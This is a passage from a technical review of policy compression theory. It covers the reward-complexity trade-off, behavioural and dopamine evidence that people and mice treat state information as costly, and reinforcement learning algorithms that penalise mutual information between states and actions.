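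The slope of the frontier is 1/β, because the best policy maximises V − I(S;A)/β. If one more nat would raise the reward by more than 1/β, the agent would do better to use more information, and if by less, to use less. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) compares the multiplier to a shadow price, the economist's term for the value of loosening a constraint slightly. At β = ln 9 in the matching task, an extra nat is worth 0.46 units of reward at the margin, and an extra bit 0.32.

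The frontier's starting reward and initial slope depend on how often each state occurs. With equally likely states, the frontier rises vertically at first, and a hundredth of a bit raises the reward from 0.5 to about 0.56. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it starts at a reward of 0.8 with a slope of 0.5 per bit, so a hundredth of a bit adds at most 0.005. Every β below ln 4 corresponds to this starting point, because the penalty on information then outweighs the reward that even a small amount of it would add. Krishnamachari writes that the multiplier approaches zero as the rate does, which is true only for equally likely states. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the tutorial's formula, log₂[(1 − D)/D], gives 2 bits per unit of reward at the starting point, which is ln 4 in nats.

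The same frontier also shows the least information an agent needs to earn a given reward. Lai and Gershman (2024) call this target reward an aspiration level in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. In the 0.8 and 0.2 task, an agent that wants a reward of 0.9 at the lowest complexity arrives at the same policy as one that wants the most reward for 0.25 bits.

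When policy complexity is more tightly limited, the best policy often treats groups of states alike. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a shop's recommendation system, in which the state is the item a customer has just bought. Recommending the ideal companion for each of 13 items has a value of 3, recommending the best-seller in the right category has a value of 2.2, and recommending the best-seller in one of two broader groups has a value of 1.6. If the 13 purchases are equally common, these policies have complexities of about 3.7, 2.0 and 1.0 bits. A system with too few bits to distinguish a laptop from a monitor can still recommend something useful to people who buy computer equipment.

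The frontier applies to an agent that considers every available action. Liu and Gershman study agents that consider only some of them, which limits both their reward and their policy complexity. Leaving out an action is harmless when the best policy would give it zero probability. In the 0.8 and 0.2 task, an agent with β below ln 4 loses nothing by not considering the rare action.

### Optimised and fixed defaults

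The marginal P\* acts as a default policy, but it is optimised along with the rest of the policy. Many methods instead fix a default ρ(a) in advance and penalise departures from it. The solution then has the same form, π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a) exp[βQ(s,a)], and is easier to compute because ρ doesn't depend on the policy.

The penalty overstates policy complexity unless ρ matches the agent's action frequencies. With a uniform default and β = ln 9 in the 0.8 and 0.2 task, the agent follows ordinary softmax and its penalty is 0.53 bits. Policy complexity accounts for 0.36 bits of this, and the other 0.17 bits arises because the agent takes the common action more often than the rare one.

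At low β, an agent with a fixed default falls back on it even if it yields little reward. A fixed default is still the better model of an agent that starts with a habit and needs effort to depart from it, which is how Genewein and colleagues interpret the default.

An agent could also learn its default. Sweeney and colleagues describe a version of this in active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as forms of statistical inference. The agent counts its actions and uses the counts to update its habits, so the default gradually moves towards the marginal. If the task stays the same for long enough, the extra penalty disappears and the policy approaches the optimum.

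### What the theory predicts about behaviour

The first prediction is a bias towards frequent actions. The logarithm of the best policy is βQ(s,a) + ln P\*(a), plus a constant for each state, so an action that is common in other states is more likely to be chosen even where it earns no reward. Lai and Gershman give an example with three equally likely states and three actions. The first action is right in two states, the second is right in the remaining state, and the third is never right. In each state, ordinary softmax chooses the two wrong actions equally often. The best policy under an information limit never uses the third action, so its only mistake in the remaining state is taking the first.

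Errors should also concentrate in rare states. In the matching task with state probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy with an average reward of 0.9 is wrong 44% of the time in the rare state and 1.6% of the time in the common one. The rare state comes up in a fifth of decisions but accounts for seven-eighths of the errors. Each action is still right 90% of the times the agent takes it. Under ordinary softmax with the same average reward, the common action is right 97% of the times the agent takes it, and the rare action 69%.

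Behaviour in a state should depend on how often that state comes up, even if its rewards stay the same. At β = ln 9, the agent's accuracy in a state is 56% when the state makes up a fifth of all decisions, 90% when it makes up half, and 98.4% when it makes up four-fifths. Ordinary softmax gives 90% in all three cases.

This last comparison holds the trade-off between reward and information fixed. A person or animal might instead have a fixed capacity, but the prediction goes in the same direction. An agent limited to 0.25 bits is right about 79% of the time in both states when they are equally likely. If the probability of one state drops to 0.2, accuracy in that state falls to 56%, while accuracy in the other rises to 98%. Lai and Gershman designed learning tasks to test for such effects in people, varying how often each stimulus appeared and how many stimuli shared a correct response.

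## Do people and animals act as if state information were costly?

If state information is costly, an agent should use less of it than it would need to maximise reward, and its errors should lean towards actions that are rewarded in other states. Psychologists and economists have found both patterns in people, and neuroscientists have found a similar bias in mice. They have had more trouble showing that the cost depends on mutual information. People may also use little information because they haven't learned the task or have stopped paying attention, and the resulting behaviour can look much the same.

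### How close people come to the frontier

An early study, in 2020, compared people's behaviour with the reward-complexity frontier using two existing data sets. In one, 91 people learned by trial and error which key went with each of three or six images. In the other, 1,000 people played *Ebb and Flow*, a game on the Lumosity website in which leaves drift across the screen. Depending on the current rule, the player reports either the direction the leaves move or the direction they point. Each combination of rule, movement and orientation counts as a state, giving 32 states in total. The players were well practised, with a median of 2,735 trials each.

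The method was to estimate each person's policy complexity, find the highest reward attainable at that complexity, and compare that maximum with the reward the person earned. The correlation between maximum and earned reward was 0.91 for the image task and 0.96 for the game.

People can fall short of the frontier even when the correlation is high. If everyone earned half the attainable reward, for example, the correlation would be perfect. In both data sets, people with low policy complexity earned less than the frontier allows, and the shortfall tended to be larger at lower complexity. Healthy volunteers in the schizophrenia study by Gershman and Lai also fell short.

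An agent can also lie exactly on the frontier when state information is not costly to it. Suppose four images are equally common, each has its own correct key, and a person who knows all the answers sometimes slips and presses one of the three wrong keys at random. The person then presses all four keys equally often overall, and the policy is the best possible at that level of complexity. In a symmetric task like this, being on the frontier shows only that errors are spread evenly.

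A person's measured distance from the frontier also depends on the statistical method. Estimating mutual information from limited data requires a prior assumption about how often each state-action pair occurs. Some priors put people above the frontier, which is impossible. Changing the prior mostly shifted all the complexity estimates up or down together.

A stricter test is whether people's choices have the same form as the best policy, in which the logarithm of an action's overall frequency has a weight of 1. When the weight was free to vary, it was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of people in the image task and 96% in the game. A model with the weight fixed at 1 also did better in a formal comparison. But these models calculated each action's frequency from a moving average over only five trials, so the result may partly reflect a habit of repeating recent key presses.

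### Biases towards frequent actions

Lai and Gershman designed three tasks in which a limit on information should produce a particular pattern of errors. They recruited 200 people online to do all three. In every task, people learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. Each task had a control condition and a condition with one change.

In the first task, one image began to appear three times as often as each of the others. In the second, one key became correct for all three images, although two of them also had another, equally good key. In the third, two images shared a correct key throughout, and the time limit dropped from two seconds to one.

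The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The last column shows how much people favoured the more frequent key, and gives two values where the bias could appear for two images.

| Change | Policy complexity | Average reward | Bias towards the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
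| One image shown more often | No clear change (0.06) | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key correct for every image | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Shorter time limit | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | 0.32 |

When one image was more common, people's mistakes on rarer images tended to be presses of the common image's key, even though the other wrong key was equally likely to be rewarded. When one key worked for every image, they preferred it to the equally rewarding alternative. Under time pressure, they pressed the shared key more often for the image where it was wrong, but their other errors did not increase reliably.

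Standard reinforcement learning doesn't predict these preferences. It predicts that two keys with equal rewards for an image will be chosen equally often for that image, regardless of their rewards for other images. Lai and Gershman also tested a model that combines reinforcement learning with working memory. Limited memory makes this model less accurate when there are more images, but it still learns about each image separately, so its errors don't favour a key that is correct for other images. Neither model has a mechanism by which a shorter time limit would change the policy.

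The results are good evidence against models that treat each image separately, but they aren't specific evidence for a cost of mutual information. Lai and Gershman told participants that several images might share a correct key. Someone who found a key that worked for one image had good reason to try it on the next, and if it worked there too, no reason to look for another. That would produce a preference for the shared key without any limit on information. Some of the extra reward in the first task may also be due to practice, since the common image had 90 trials instead of 30.

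People with lower policy complexity showed more bias, with a correlation of −0.82 in the shared-key task and −0.18 in the image-frequency task. Both measures are calculated from the same choices, so some relation is expected. It isn't inevitable, though, because someone who presses keys at random has low complexity and no bias.

### A safe option under time pressure

Liu and Gershman used a task in which random errors are much worse than a simple habit. There were six images and seven keys. Each image had one correct key, which earned 1 point, and five wrong ones, which each lost 0.18 points. The seventh key always earned 0.2 points. Participants had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond, depending on the block, and lost a point if they missed the deadline.

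Someone who ignores the image should always press the safe key. Choosing at random among the other six keys earns only 0.017 points on average, and choosing at random among all seven earns 0.043. So a person who saves information efficiently should behave quite differently from one who just becomes more erratic.

With shorter deadlines, people used fewer bits, earned less and pressed the safe key more often, as the theory predicts. They also used fewer different keys. Most came fairly close to the frontier, but 13 of the 75 people in the analysis earned well below the 0.2 points available from the safe key alone. These 13 had low policy complexity but used six or seven keys, so their choices varied but depended little on the image.

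Liu and Gershman suggest that these 13 people may have had inaccurate ideas of what each key was worth. In simulations, adding random errors to the values of the keys produced similarly poor results at low complexity. Across all 75 people, accuracy in training had a correlation of 0.79 with policy complexity in the main test. That fits the idea that people adjust how much information they use to match what they have learned, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who had learned less had less information to use. The analysis excluded another 26 people for missing too many deadlines, and they may have been among the people most affected by time pressure.

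### The link with reaction time

People who use more information tend to respond more slowly. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, the correlation between policy complexity and average reaction time ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. In the task with the safe key, each extra bit of policy complexity was associated with about 0.27 seconds more reaction time, although the deadlines probably account for some of this, since they limited both complexity and reaction time.

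Lai and Gershman explain the link between policy complexity and reaction time by supposing that the brain stores the state as a string of bits and reads the bits at a constant rate until they identify an action. If the code is efficient, its average length is close to the policy complexity, so reaction time should rise linearly with complexity. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (2024) suggests that limits on policy complexity may explain some cases in which people give up accuracy for speed.

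The correlation doesn't establish this mechanism, because a person who looks longer at an image may gather better evidence about it. That would make responses both slower and more accurate, and greater accuracy usually means higher policy complexity. The correlation does count against the two comparison models as Lai and Gershman fitted them, since both predicted that people with higher policy complexity would respond faster.

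Policy complexity alone can't explain reaction times, because as people learn a task, the complexity of their policies may rise while their responses get faster. Lai and Gershman therefore predict reaction time from two quantities, the policy cost of the chosen action and the randomness of the policy in the current state. People respond more slowly when undecided between several actions.

Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, object that the theory treats this remaining randomness as free even though it slows people down. They propose a total cost of

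I(S;A) + η H(A|S)

where η is at least 0 and less than 1. Always pressing the same key costs nothing, while choosing evenly among four keys costs 2η bits, although both have zero policy complexity. The new best policy has the same form as before, except that the exponent is multiplied by 1/(1 − η), which makes choices more decisive.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted this model to data. They suggest that its extra cost on randomness could help explain why people fall short of the frontier. That explanation seems unlikely for the 13 people who ignored a valuable safe key, because their choices were too random and the cost should have made them less random.

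### Is there a fixed capacity?

The theory can describe two kinds of limit. A person may have a fixed capacity, measured in bits per decision, or may be able to use more information at a higher cost. With a fixed capacity, people already at the limit should not use more bits when the stakes rise.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) tested this in four experiments in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*. Participants again learned which key went with each image. After exclusions, the experiments had 97, 99, 153 and 119 participants. The first varied the delay between trials (0, 0.5 or 2 seconds). The second used sets of two, four or six images, and the third used sets of two, six or seven. The fourth varied the size of the reward.

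The delay matters because people had a fixed amount of time to earn as much as they could. Suppose a guess takes 0.3 seconds and earns 0.25 on average, while a considered answer takes 0.9 seconds and earns 0.7. With no delay, guessing earns slightly more per second (0.83 compared with 0.78). With a two-second delay after each response, the considered answer earns more than twice as much per second as the guess. People should therefore use more information when the delay is longer, and they did. They also used more with larger sets of images and with larger rewards.

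Even after allowing for time, people used fewer bits than would have earned them the most. Liu and colleagues compared three explanations: that information has no mental cost, that each bit costs the same, and that the cost has a quadratic part,

cost = θ₁ I(S;A) + θ₂ I(S;A)²

When θ₂ is positive, each additional bit carries a larger penalty than the one before. The table shows how well each model predicted data left out of the fitting. Higher scores are better.

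| Experiment | No cost | Same cost per bit | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between trials | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| Up to six images | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| Up to seven images | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Size of reward | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The quadratic model did best in every experiment, but most of the improvement came from including any cost at all. In the first three experiments, going from no cost to a constant cost per bit raised the score by 276 to 606, and making the cost quadratic added only another 28 to 37. In the fourth, making it quadratic added 127, but that experiment needed a special assumption.

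In the experiment's low-reward block, a correct answer usually paid 0.025 cents and a wrong one 0.024 cents. Pressing the right key instead of a wrong one was worth 0.0008 cents on average, or less than a tenth of a cent over the whole block. Someone who cared only about money should have ignored the images, but people still used information about them. To explain this, Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct answer was worth 75% as much to people in the low-reward block as in the high-reward block, where it usually paid 2.5 cents. They call the assumption ad hoc. People probably do like being right, but the choice of 75% affects how steeply the cost of information appears to rise.

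If the cost rises in this way, a person's capacity is hard to measure, because people may stop using more information when the next bit isn't worth the effort, even though they could use it if they had to. Liu and colleagues call this a soft ceiling. They acknowledge that their participants hadn't reached one, since policy complexity was still rising between six and seven images.

The cost models also assume that people use the best policy available at their chosen complexity. If some people hadn't learned all the keys, the models would count their ignorance as a mental cost. This is a particular concern in the third experiment, where training lasted three minutes regardless of the number of images, so people had less practice with each image in the larger sets. Liu and colleagues registered their predictions about behaviour in advance but chose the cost models afterwards.

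Better evidence against a fixed capacity comes from economics, where models of costly information are called rational inattention models. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't depend on mutual information. If a person has a fixed set of ways to learn about the state, all free to use, they should use the best one even for a small prize. Accuracy in simple tasks should therefore stay the same when only the prize for a correct answer changes.

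They applied the test to several earlier experiments. In one, people saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. The prize was a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning a fixed sum. Accuracy rose with the prize, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%. The published choice frequencies imply a policy complexity of about 0.09 bits with the smallest prize and 0.19 bits with the largest. The assumption of fixed capacity also failed in tasks where people recognised shapes or counted balls. It did not clearly fail in a task where they judged angles, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much there.

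The ball data also fit poorly with a constant cost per bit. In a symmetric task with two choices, such a cost implies that the odds of being right are exp(β × reward). The odds were about two to one with a 5% chance of winning. With a 40% chance, which is eight times as large, they should have been about 2⁸, or 256 to one, for an accuracy above 99%. Actual accuracy was 71%. These are averages over many people, whose costs may have differed, but Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that individuals typically responded less to incentives than a constant cost predicts.

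People's behaviour therefore lies between what a fixed capacity and a constant cost per bit would predict. They use more information when it is worth more, but the increase is much smaller than a constant cost would imply. This pattern can arise if each additional bit costs more than the last. Individuals are also somewhat consistent across tasks. In Lai and Gershman's control conditions, average policy complexity was about the same in all three tasks, and a person's complexity in one task correlated with their complexity in another at 0.43 to 0.57. This could reflect lasting differences in ability or in willingness to make an effort.

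### Costs that mutual information leaves out

Fang and Sims, in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed data from 78 people who learned which of three keys went with each of two to six images. People learned more slowly when there were more images, even though the policy complexity needed for perfect performance hardly changed. With three keys, it can't exceed 1.58 bits. People's estimated policy complexity fell as the number of images grew, whereas a fixed capacity would have kept it level.

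Fang and Sims conclude that people also use capacity to identify the image. They also count the information that passes from the image to an internal representation of it, which grows with the number of images even if the number of keys stays the same. In one of their models, the total levelled off at about 2 nats (2.9 bits), as a fixed overall capacity would predict.

The comparison of models is less decisive. On a measure of error where lower is better, the basic policy-complexity model scored 26,300 and the best model with both costs scored 25,785. But that model also had a separate trade-off between reward and information for each number of images. When Fang and Sims added this flexibility to the policy-complexity model, its score improved to 25,890, so most of the advantage came from the flexibility. Their other model with both costs scored 26,348, slightly worse than the basic policy-complexity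 model.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with policy complexity rising as they added images. Their tasks had at least as many keys as images, so a larger set of images allowed a more complex policy. Policy complexity evidently depends on the number of available actions as well as the person's limits, so a figure from one task can't be applied directly to another.

Mutual information also ignores how similar two states are. If each action pays the same in two states, a model with a cost based on mutual information predicts the same behaviour in both. Dean and Neligh tested this by asking people to judge numbers of red balls. People found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the rewards were the same. The best-fitting models assigned a higher cost to telling similar states apart and allowed a more flexible response to incentives. The published version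 of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023), reports that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not as a cost linear in mutual information implies.

Dean and Neligh also have evidence that people choose how much to attend. In one experiment, adding a new option made people more likely to choose an option that was already there. This can't happen in standard models with fixed attention and noisy choices, but it can if the new option makes it worthwhile for people to look more closely at the balls and they then see that an old option is better. In a separate experiment, 81% of people made choices consistent with some cost of information, though that cost need not be mutual information.

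### Mice and dopamine

Gershman and Lak looked for the same trade-off in recordings from five mice over 55 sessions. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. The contrast of the pattern varied, which gave nine states. Correct answers on one side earned twice as much water as those on the other, and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks of trials.

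The mice came close to the frontier, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. They were also biased towards whichever side they chose more often in the session, and a model of their choices fitted better when it included this bias. But the mice could also make errors because a faint pattern is hard to see, and mutual information doesn't capture that difficulty. Gershman and Lak allowed for some uncertainty about the pattern by blending the values of neighbouring contrast levels, so their model combines a limit on information with an assumption about perception.

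They then looked at dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from rewards. Dopamine neurons respond strongly when a reward is better than expected and weakly when it is no better. This difference between actual and expected reward is called the prediction error. Gershman and Lak proposed that the brain also subtracts the policy cost:

prediction error = reward − expected reward − log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

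An action that depends heavily on the state would then produce a smaller learning signal, which would steer the animal towards simpler policies. A test of this idea used a linear regression to predict the dopamine response from the amount of water, the average reward for the chosen action with that pattern, and the policy cost. Dopamine increased with the amount of water and decreased with the average reward and the policy cost. The t-values for policy cost and average reward were similar, at −15.5 and −15.7.

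Policy cost and the amount of water had a correlation of 0.53, because actions that suit the pattern have a higher policy cost and earn more water. The result therefore depends on the regression separating the two correctly. Including policy cost improved the model even after Gershman and Lak allowed for the extra parameter. But if dopamine levels off as the amount of water increases, a linear model could attribute some of that levelling off to policy cost. Policy cost also tends to be high when the pattern is clear and the mouse can be confident of a reward. Dopamine responses are smaller when a reward is expected, and a linear term for average reward may not remove all of that effect.

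In sessions where a mouse's choices were more sensitive to reward, its dopamine responses were too (correlation 0.33). An early version of the paper stated that suppressing dopamine reduced the animals' sensitivity to rewards, but the abstract of the published version by Gershman and Lak reports only the correlation. To show that dopamine makes policies simpler, researchers would have to change the dopamine response to rewards and see whether the animals' policy complexity changed too.

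## What happens when reinforcement learning penalises state information?

In most of the tasks so far, the agent makes one choice, and the next state doesn't depend on it. In reinforcement learning, an action usually affects which state comes next. An agent penalised for using state information can therefore reduce the penalty in two ways. It can make its actions depend less on the current state, or it can move towards states in which it needs less information.

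### A penalty at every step

Suppose the agent in state sₜ takes action aₜ and earns the reward R(sₜ,aₜ). Let ρ(a) be a default policy that is the same in every state. The agent pays for departing from the default at each step, so it maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) − (1/β) log[π(aₜ|sₜ) / ρ(aₜ)] ) ]

E is the average over possible runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Maximum-entropy learning is the special case in which ρ is uniform.

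The agent can also learn the default. For a given policy, changing ρ affects neither the rewards nor the states that the agent meets, so the best ρ is the one with the smallest average penalty. As in the single-choice case, that is the marginal action distribution P, provided that each state counts in proportion to the agent's discounted visits to it. With this default, the expected total penalty over an endless run is

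I(S;A) / [β(1 − γ)]

where 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues derive this result, although their algorithm counts visits without discounting them, which makes its estimate of the best default somewhat biased.

For a fixed default policy ρ(a), the best policy has the same form as before, π\*(a|s) = ρ(a) exp[βQ(s,a)] / Z(s). But Q(s,a) is now the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, net of all later information penalties. An action can therefore be less likely because it leads to states where acting well incurs a large information penalty.

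### Why the agent can't update one state at a time

Value iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that might follow, and repeats until the values settle. Within each round, it can treat every state separately. This is still true when the penalty is measured against a fixed default, because the penalty for an action in one state doesn't depend on what the agent does in the others.

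Leibfried and Grau-Moya point out that a learned default does interfere, because the marginal action distribution depends on behaviour in every state. Suppose an agent moves right on 95% of its steps and left on 5%. If it always turns left at a particular junction, the penalty is log₂(1 ÷ 0.05), or 4.3 bits, each time. If the agent changed its behaviour elsewhere so that half of all its moves were to the left, the penalty for the same turn would be 1 bit. The best action at the junction may therefore change even though the junction and its rewards have not.

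The visitation distribution causes a further problem, since it changes with the policy too. Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid this in their theory by fixing the weight p(s) of each state in advance. For a given set of state values V, they then alternate between two updates:

1. Hold the policy fixed and set ρ(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s).
2. Hold the default fixed and set π(a|s) proportional to ρ(a) exp{β[R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]}, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next.

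This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with long-run value in place of immediate reward. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that it converges to the best combination of policy and default. If it starts from a uniformly random policy over n actions, its average shortfall after M rounds is at most ln n / (βM). With four actions and β = 1, for example, the average shortfall after 100 rounds is at most about 0.014 units of reward.

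The proof covers a single round of value iteration, in which V stays fixed. It doesn't show that the values settle when the program repeats the whole procedure, although they did in a test on a 16-by-16 grid. It also assumes that the state weights don't depend on the policy, which is unrealistic when an agent's actions determine where it goes. For larger tasks, Leibfried and Grau-Moya drop this assumption and estimate the default from the agent's recent actions.

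### Games and simulated robots

Grau-Moya and colleagues built the penalty into soft Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action and normally uses an entropy bonus. After every step, their algorithm moves the default slightly towards the policy in the current state. When the agent explores, it draws an action from this default instead of choosing uniformly. In the corridor task, where moving right is nearly always correct, their algorithm learned faster than soft Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning. On an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to move left exactly once, it did about as well as the others.

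Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents on 19 Atari video games, with 50 million steps per game, and scored them on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The new method's best scores during training averaged 413%, compared with 389% for soft Q-learning and 356% for a deep Q-network, the standard method without a penalty. It was best on 11 of the 19 games. As they acknowledge, an agent's best score during training isn't a robust measure. They already named a different algorithm as the state of the art in 2019, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

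The Atari agents are also weak evidence about simple policies, because β grows during training and the penalty fades as the agent's value estimates improve. By the end, the agent is close to an ordinary Q-learner with no limit on information. The penalty seems to have helped the agents learn, but the policies that scored highly were not tightly limited. Better exploration doesn't explain most of the gain, because soft Q-learning improved only slightly when Grau-Moya and colleagues gave it the same exploration rule on eight of the games.

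Grau-Moya and colleagues describe one case in which their method could fail. Suppose an action is essential once in a long task but harmful everywhere else. The default may give it so little probability that the agent never tries it at the right moment. The penalty need not be a serious obstacle for an agent that already knows when to use the action. Using it once in 1,000 steps takes about 10 bits on that step, but only 0.01 bits per step on average. The danger is that the agent never learns when to use it, so they suggest mixing in some uniformly random exploration.

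Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. Their algorithm, MIRACLE, trains one neural network to choose actions and another to match the overall distribution of past actions, which serves as the default. They compared it with soft actor-critic, a widely used method with an entropy bonus, using implementations that differed only in the default. Over ten runs per task, MIRACLE consistently did better on the simpler robots. Results on the more complex ones were mixed. The clearest gain was on a four-legged robot called Ant, though performance in one of the ten runs began to fall late in training.

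MIRACLE's advantage did not hold in a later comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained MIRACLE and soft actor-critic on eight tasks from a different collection of simulated robots, and soft actor-critic generally performed better. Their method, which rewards action sequences that a standard file-compression program can shorten, beat both on most tasks. When they added noise to the agents' observations, MIRACLE lost a smaller share of its reward than their method but still earned less.

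Saanum and colleagues also show a limitation of penalising each action separately. In a navigation task, the shortest path to the goal alternated between moving up and moving right. MIRACLE tended to go all the way up and then all the way right. The alternating path follows a simple pattern, but a default that ignores earlier actions can't use it.

### Coping with a changed environment

If a penalty discourages an agent from fitting its behaviour too closely to one environment, it might help when the environment changes. Malloy, Sims and colleagues tested this in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (2020), using an algorithm they call the capacity-limited actor-critic. Unlike the Atari agents, their agents are trained with a constant weight on the information penalty, so the final policy is still pushed towards simplicity. The algorithm represents the default as a bell curve and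 keeps a running estimate of its mean and variance.

One test used a chain of five states. In each state, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depends on how far that number is from a hidden target. The targets changed every 50,000 steps but always came from the same distribution, which had a mean of about 0.29. After the last change, the capacity-limited agents did poorly at first, then recovered quickly and outperformed both soft actor-critic and a version of the same algorithm with a fading penalty. Malloy and colleagues suggest the agents had learned a useful default near the typical target. The researchers designed this task to bring out the difference between the methods, so the result doesn't show how common the benefit is.

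Malloy and colleagues also trained agents to balance a double pendulum and to control a four-legged walker, then changed the friction, mass, applied force and gravity by up to 10%. The capacity-limited agents kept most of their performance, while the others lost much more. The tests used only 20 agents of each kind for the pendulum and eight for the walker. The agents with a fading penalty also used the team's own adaptation of the earlier method, not the original program.

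The penalty per bit is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards double, the same penalty matters half as much. Malloy and colleagues therefore describe a version that takes a target number of bits and adjusts the penalty during training until the policy meets that target.

Wu and Sims studied adaptation in smaller worlds with MI-SARSA, an algorithm they published in September 2026. It modifies SARSA, a standard method that updates an action's value using the reward and the value of the agent's next action. MI-SARSA subtracts the information penalty from each reward and uses a running average of the agent's actions as the default.

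The researchers tested the information penalty on Frozen Lake and on Cliff Walking, a four-by-twelve grid where an agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. They varied the penalty's weight, 1/β, from 0 to 5, and trained 50 agents at each value. In both worlds, agents with higher policy complexity earned more reward.

Wu and Sims call the resulting curves reward-complexity frontiers, but the algorithm doesn't necessarily find the best policy at each level of complexity. It chooses actions by applying softmax, with a temperature τ, to the learned values. In a task with a single choice, these rules settle on a policy proportional to

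P(a)^[1/(1 + βτ)] × exp[βR(s,a)/(1 + βτ)]

The best policy would give the logarithm of P(a) a weight of 1, but MI-SARSA gives it a weight of 1/(1 + βτ), which is always less than 1. As the penalty on information becomes very large, the best policy always takes the single action that is best on average, while MI-SARSA still mixes actions at random. MI-SARSA's simplest policies therefore lose more reward than the limit on information alone would cause.

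To test adaptation, Wu and Sims trained each agent on a series of 20 maps, with 100 episodes on each. The holes in Frozen Lake and the three monsters in Cliff Walking were in different places on each map. They compared the agent's average return in its first 20 episodes on a new map with its average return in the last 20 on the old one. With little or no penalty on state information, return fell sharply at each change. A larger penalty made the fall smaller, but it also lowered the return agents eventually reached on each map.

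The smaller fall is only partly a benefit, because an agent with a low return before the change has less to lose. At the highest penalties, return sometimes rose after a change, which Wu and Sims attribute to slow learning, as the agents were still improving when the map changed. A smaller fall also doesn't guarantee that the penalised agent gets a higher return on the new map than the agent it is compared with, even just after the change.

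MI-SARSA also comes with predicted reaction times. Wu and Sims compute them from the formula

reaction time in state s = RT₀ + m × D(π(·|s) ‖ P)

with RT₀ set to 0.001 and m to 1, values that they chose arbitrarily. The formula gives slow responses near holes, near the goal and along the narrow path above the cliff, because the policy departs most from the default there. They did not measure any reaction times or fit the model to human data, so the simulations can't count as evidence that policy complexity slows people down.

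### Random responses or a fixed sequence

Researchers can prove more about linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, plus random noise. The objective penalises the square of the control and of the state's distance from its target. Engineers often use such problems as test cases because they have exact solutions. *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) derives the best policy for any bell-curve default, and the best default for any policy of the corresponding form. Alternating between these two steps never makes the objective worse.

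*On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025) examines how the best policy changes with the size of the penalty on information about the state. If the penalty is small enough, the best policy responds to the state with some added randomness. It becomes a fixed, non-random sequence of actions that ignores the state once the penalty is large enough.

A single-decision case shows how one turns into the other. Suppose the state is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, the ideal action equals the state, and an action at distance d from the ideal has a loss of d²/2. Enami and Kashima's formulas give the figures below. The last column shows the randomness that an entropy bonus of the same size would produce.

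| Price of information, 1/β | Average response, as a share of the ideal | Variance of the random part | Policy complexity (bits) | Variance with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 or more |

An exact response to a continuous state, however slight, would reveal the state completely, so at lower penalty weights the agent limits the information in its actions by responding less and adding noise. Once the weight reaches 1, responding no longer gains enough reward to offset the penalty, and noise would only reduce the reward. As the weight increases, policy complexity therefore never rises, but randomness can rise and then fall. Under an entropy bonus, the average response stays at 100% of the ideal, while the noise grows without limit as the bonus increases.

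With several controls, each combination has its own threshold. The best policy may respond to the state through one combination while holding another fixed. Enami and Kashima's guarantees cover only sufficiently low or high penalties, but in a simulation with two controls they found this mixed behaviour at penalties in between.

If the penalty on state information is high enough, the agent learns a fixed sequence of actions even in an unstable system, where small disturbances grow unless the agent corrects them. It ends with a large error because using the information needed to prevent that error would incur a larger penalty. An agent can therefore have zero policy complexity even in a task where ignoring the state seriously harms performance.

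The fixed sequence incurs no information penalty here because each time step has its own default. Grau-Moya and colleagues use one default for the whole run. An agent might alternate between left and right on a fixed schedule and meet different states at odd and even steps. Its penalty is then zero with a separate default for each step, but 1 bit per step with a single default, because an observer who sees the state can tell which action comes next.

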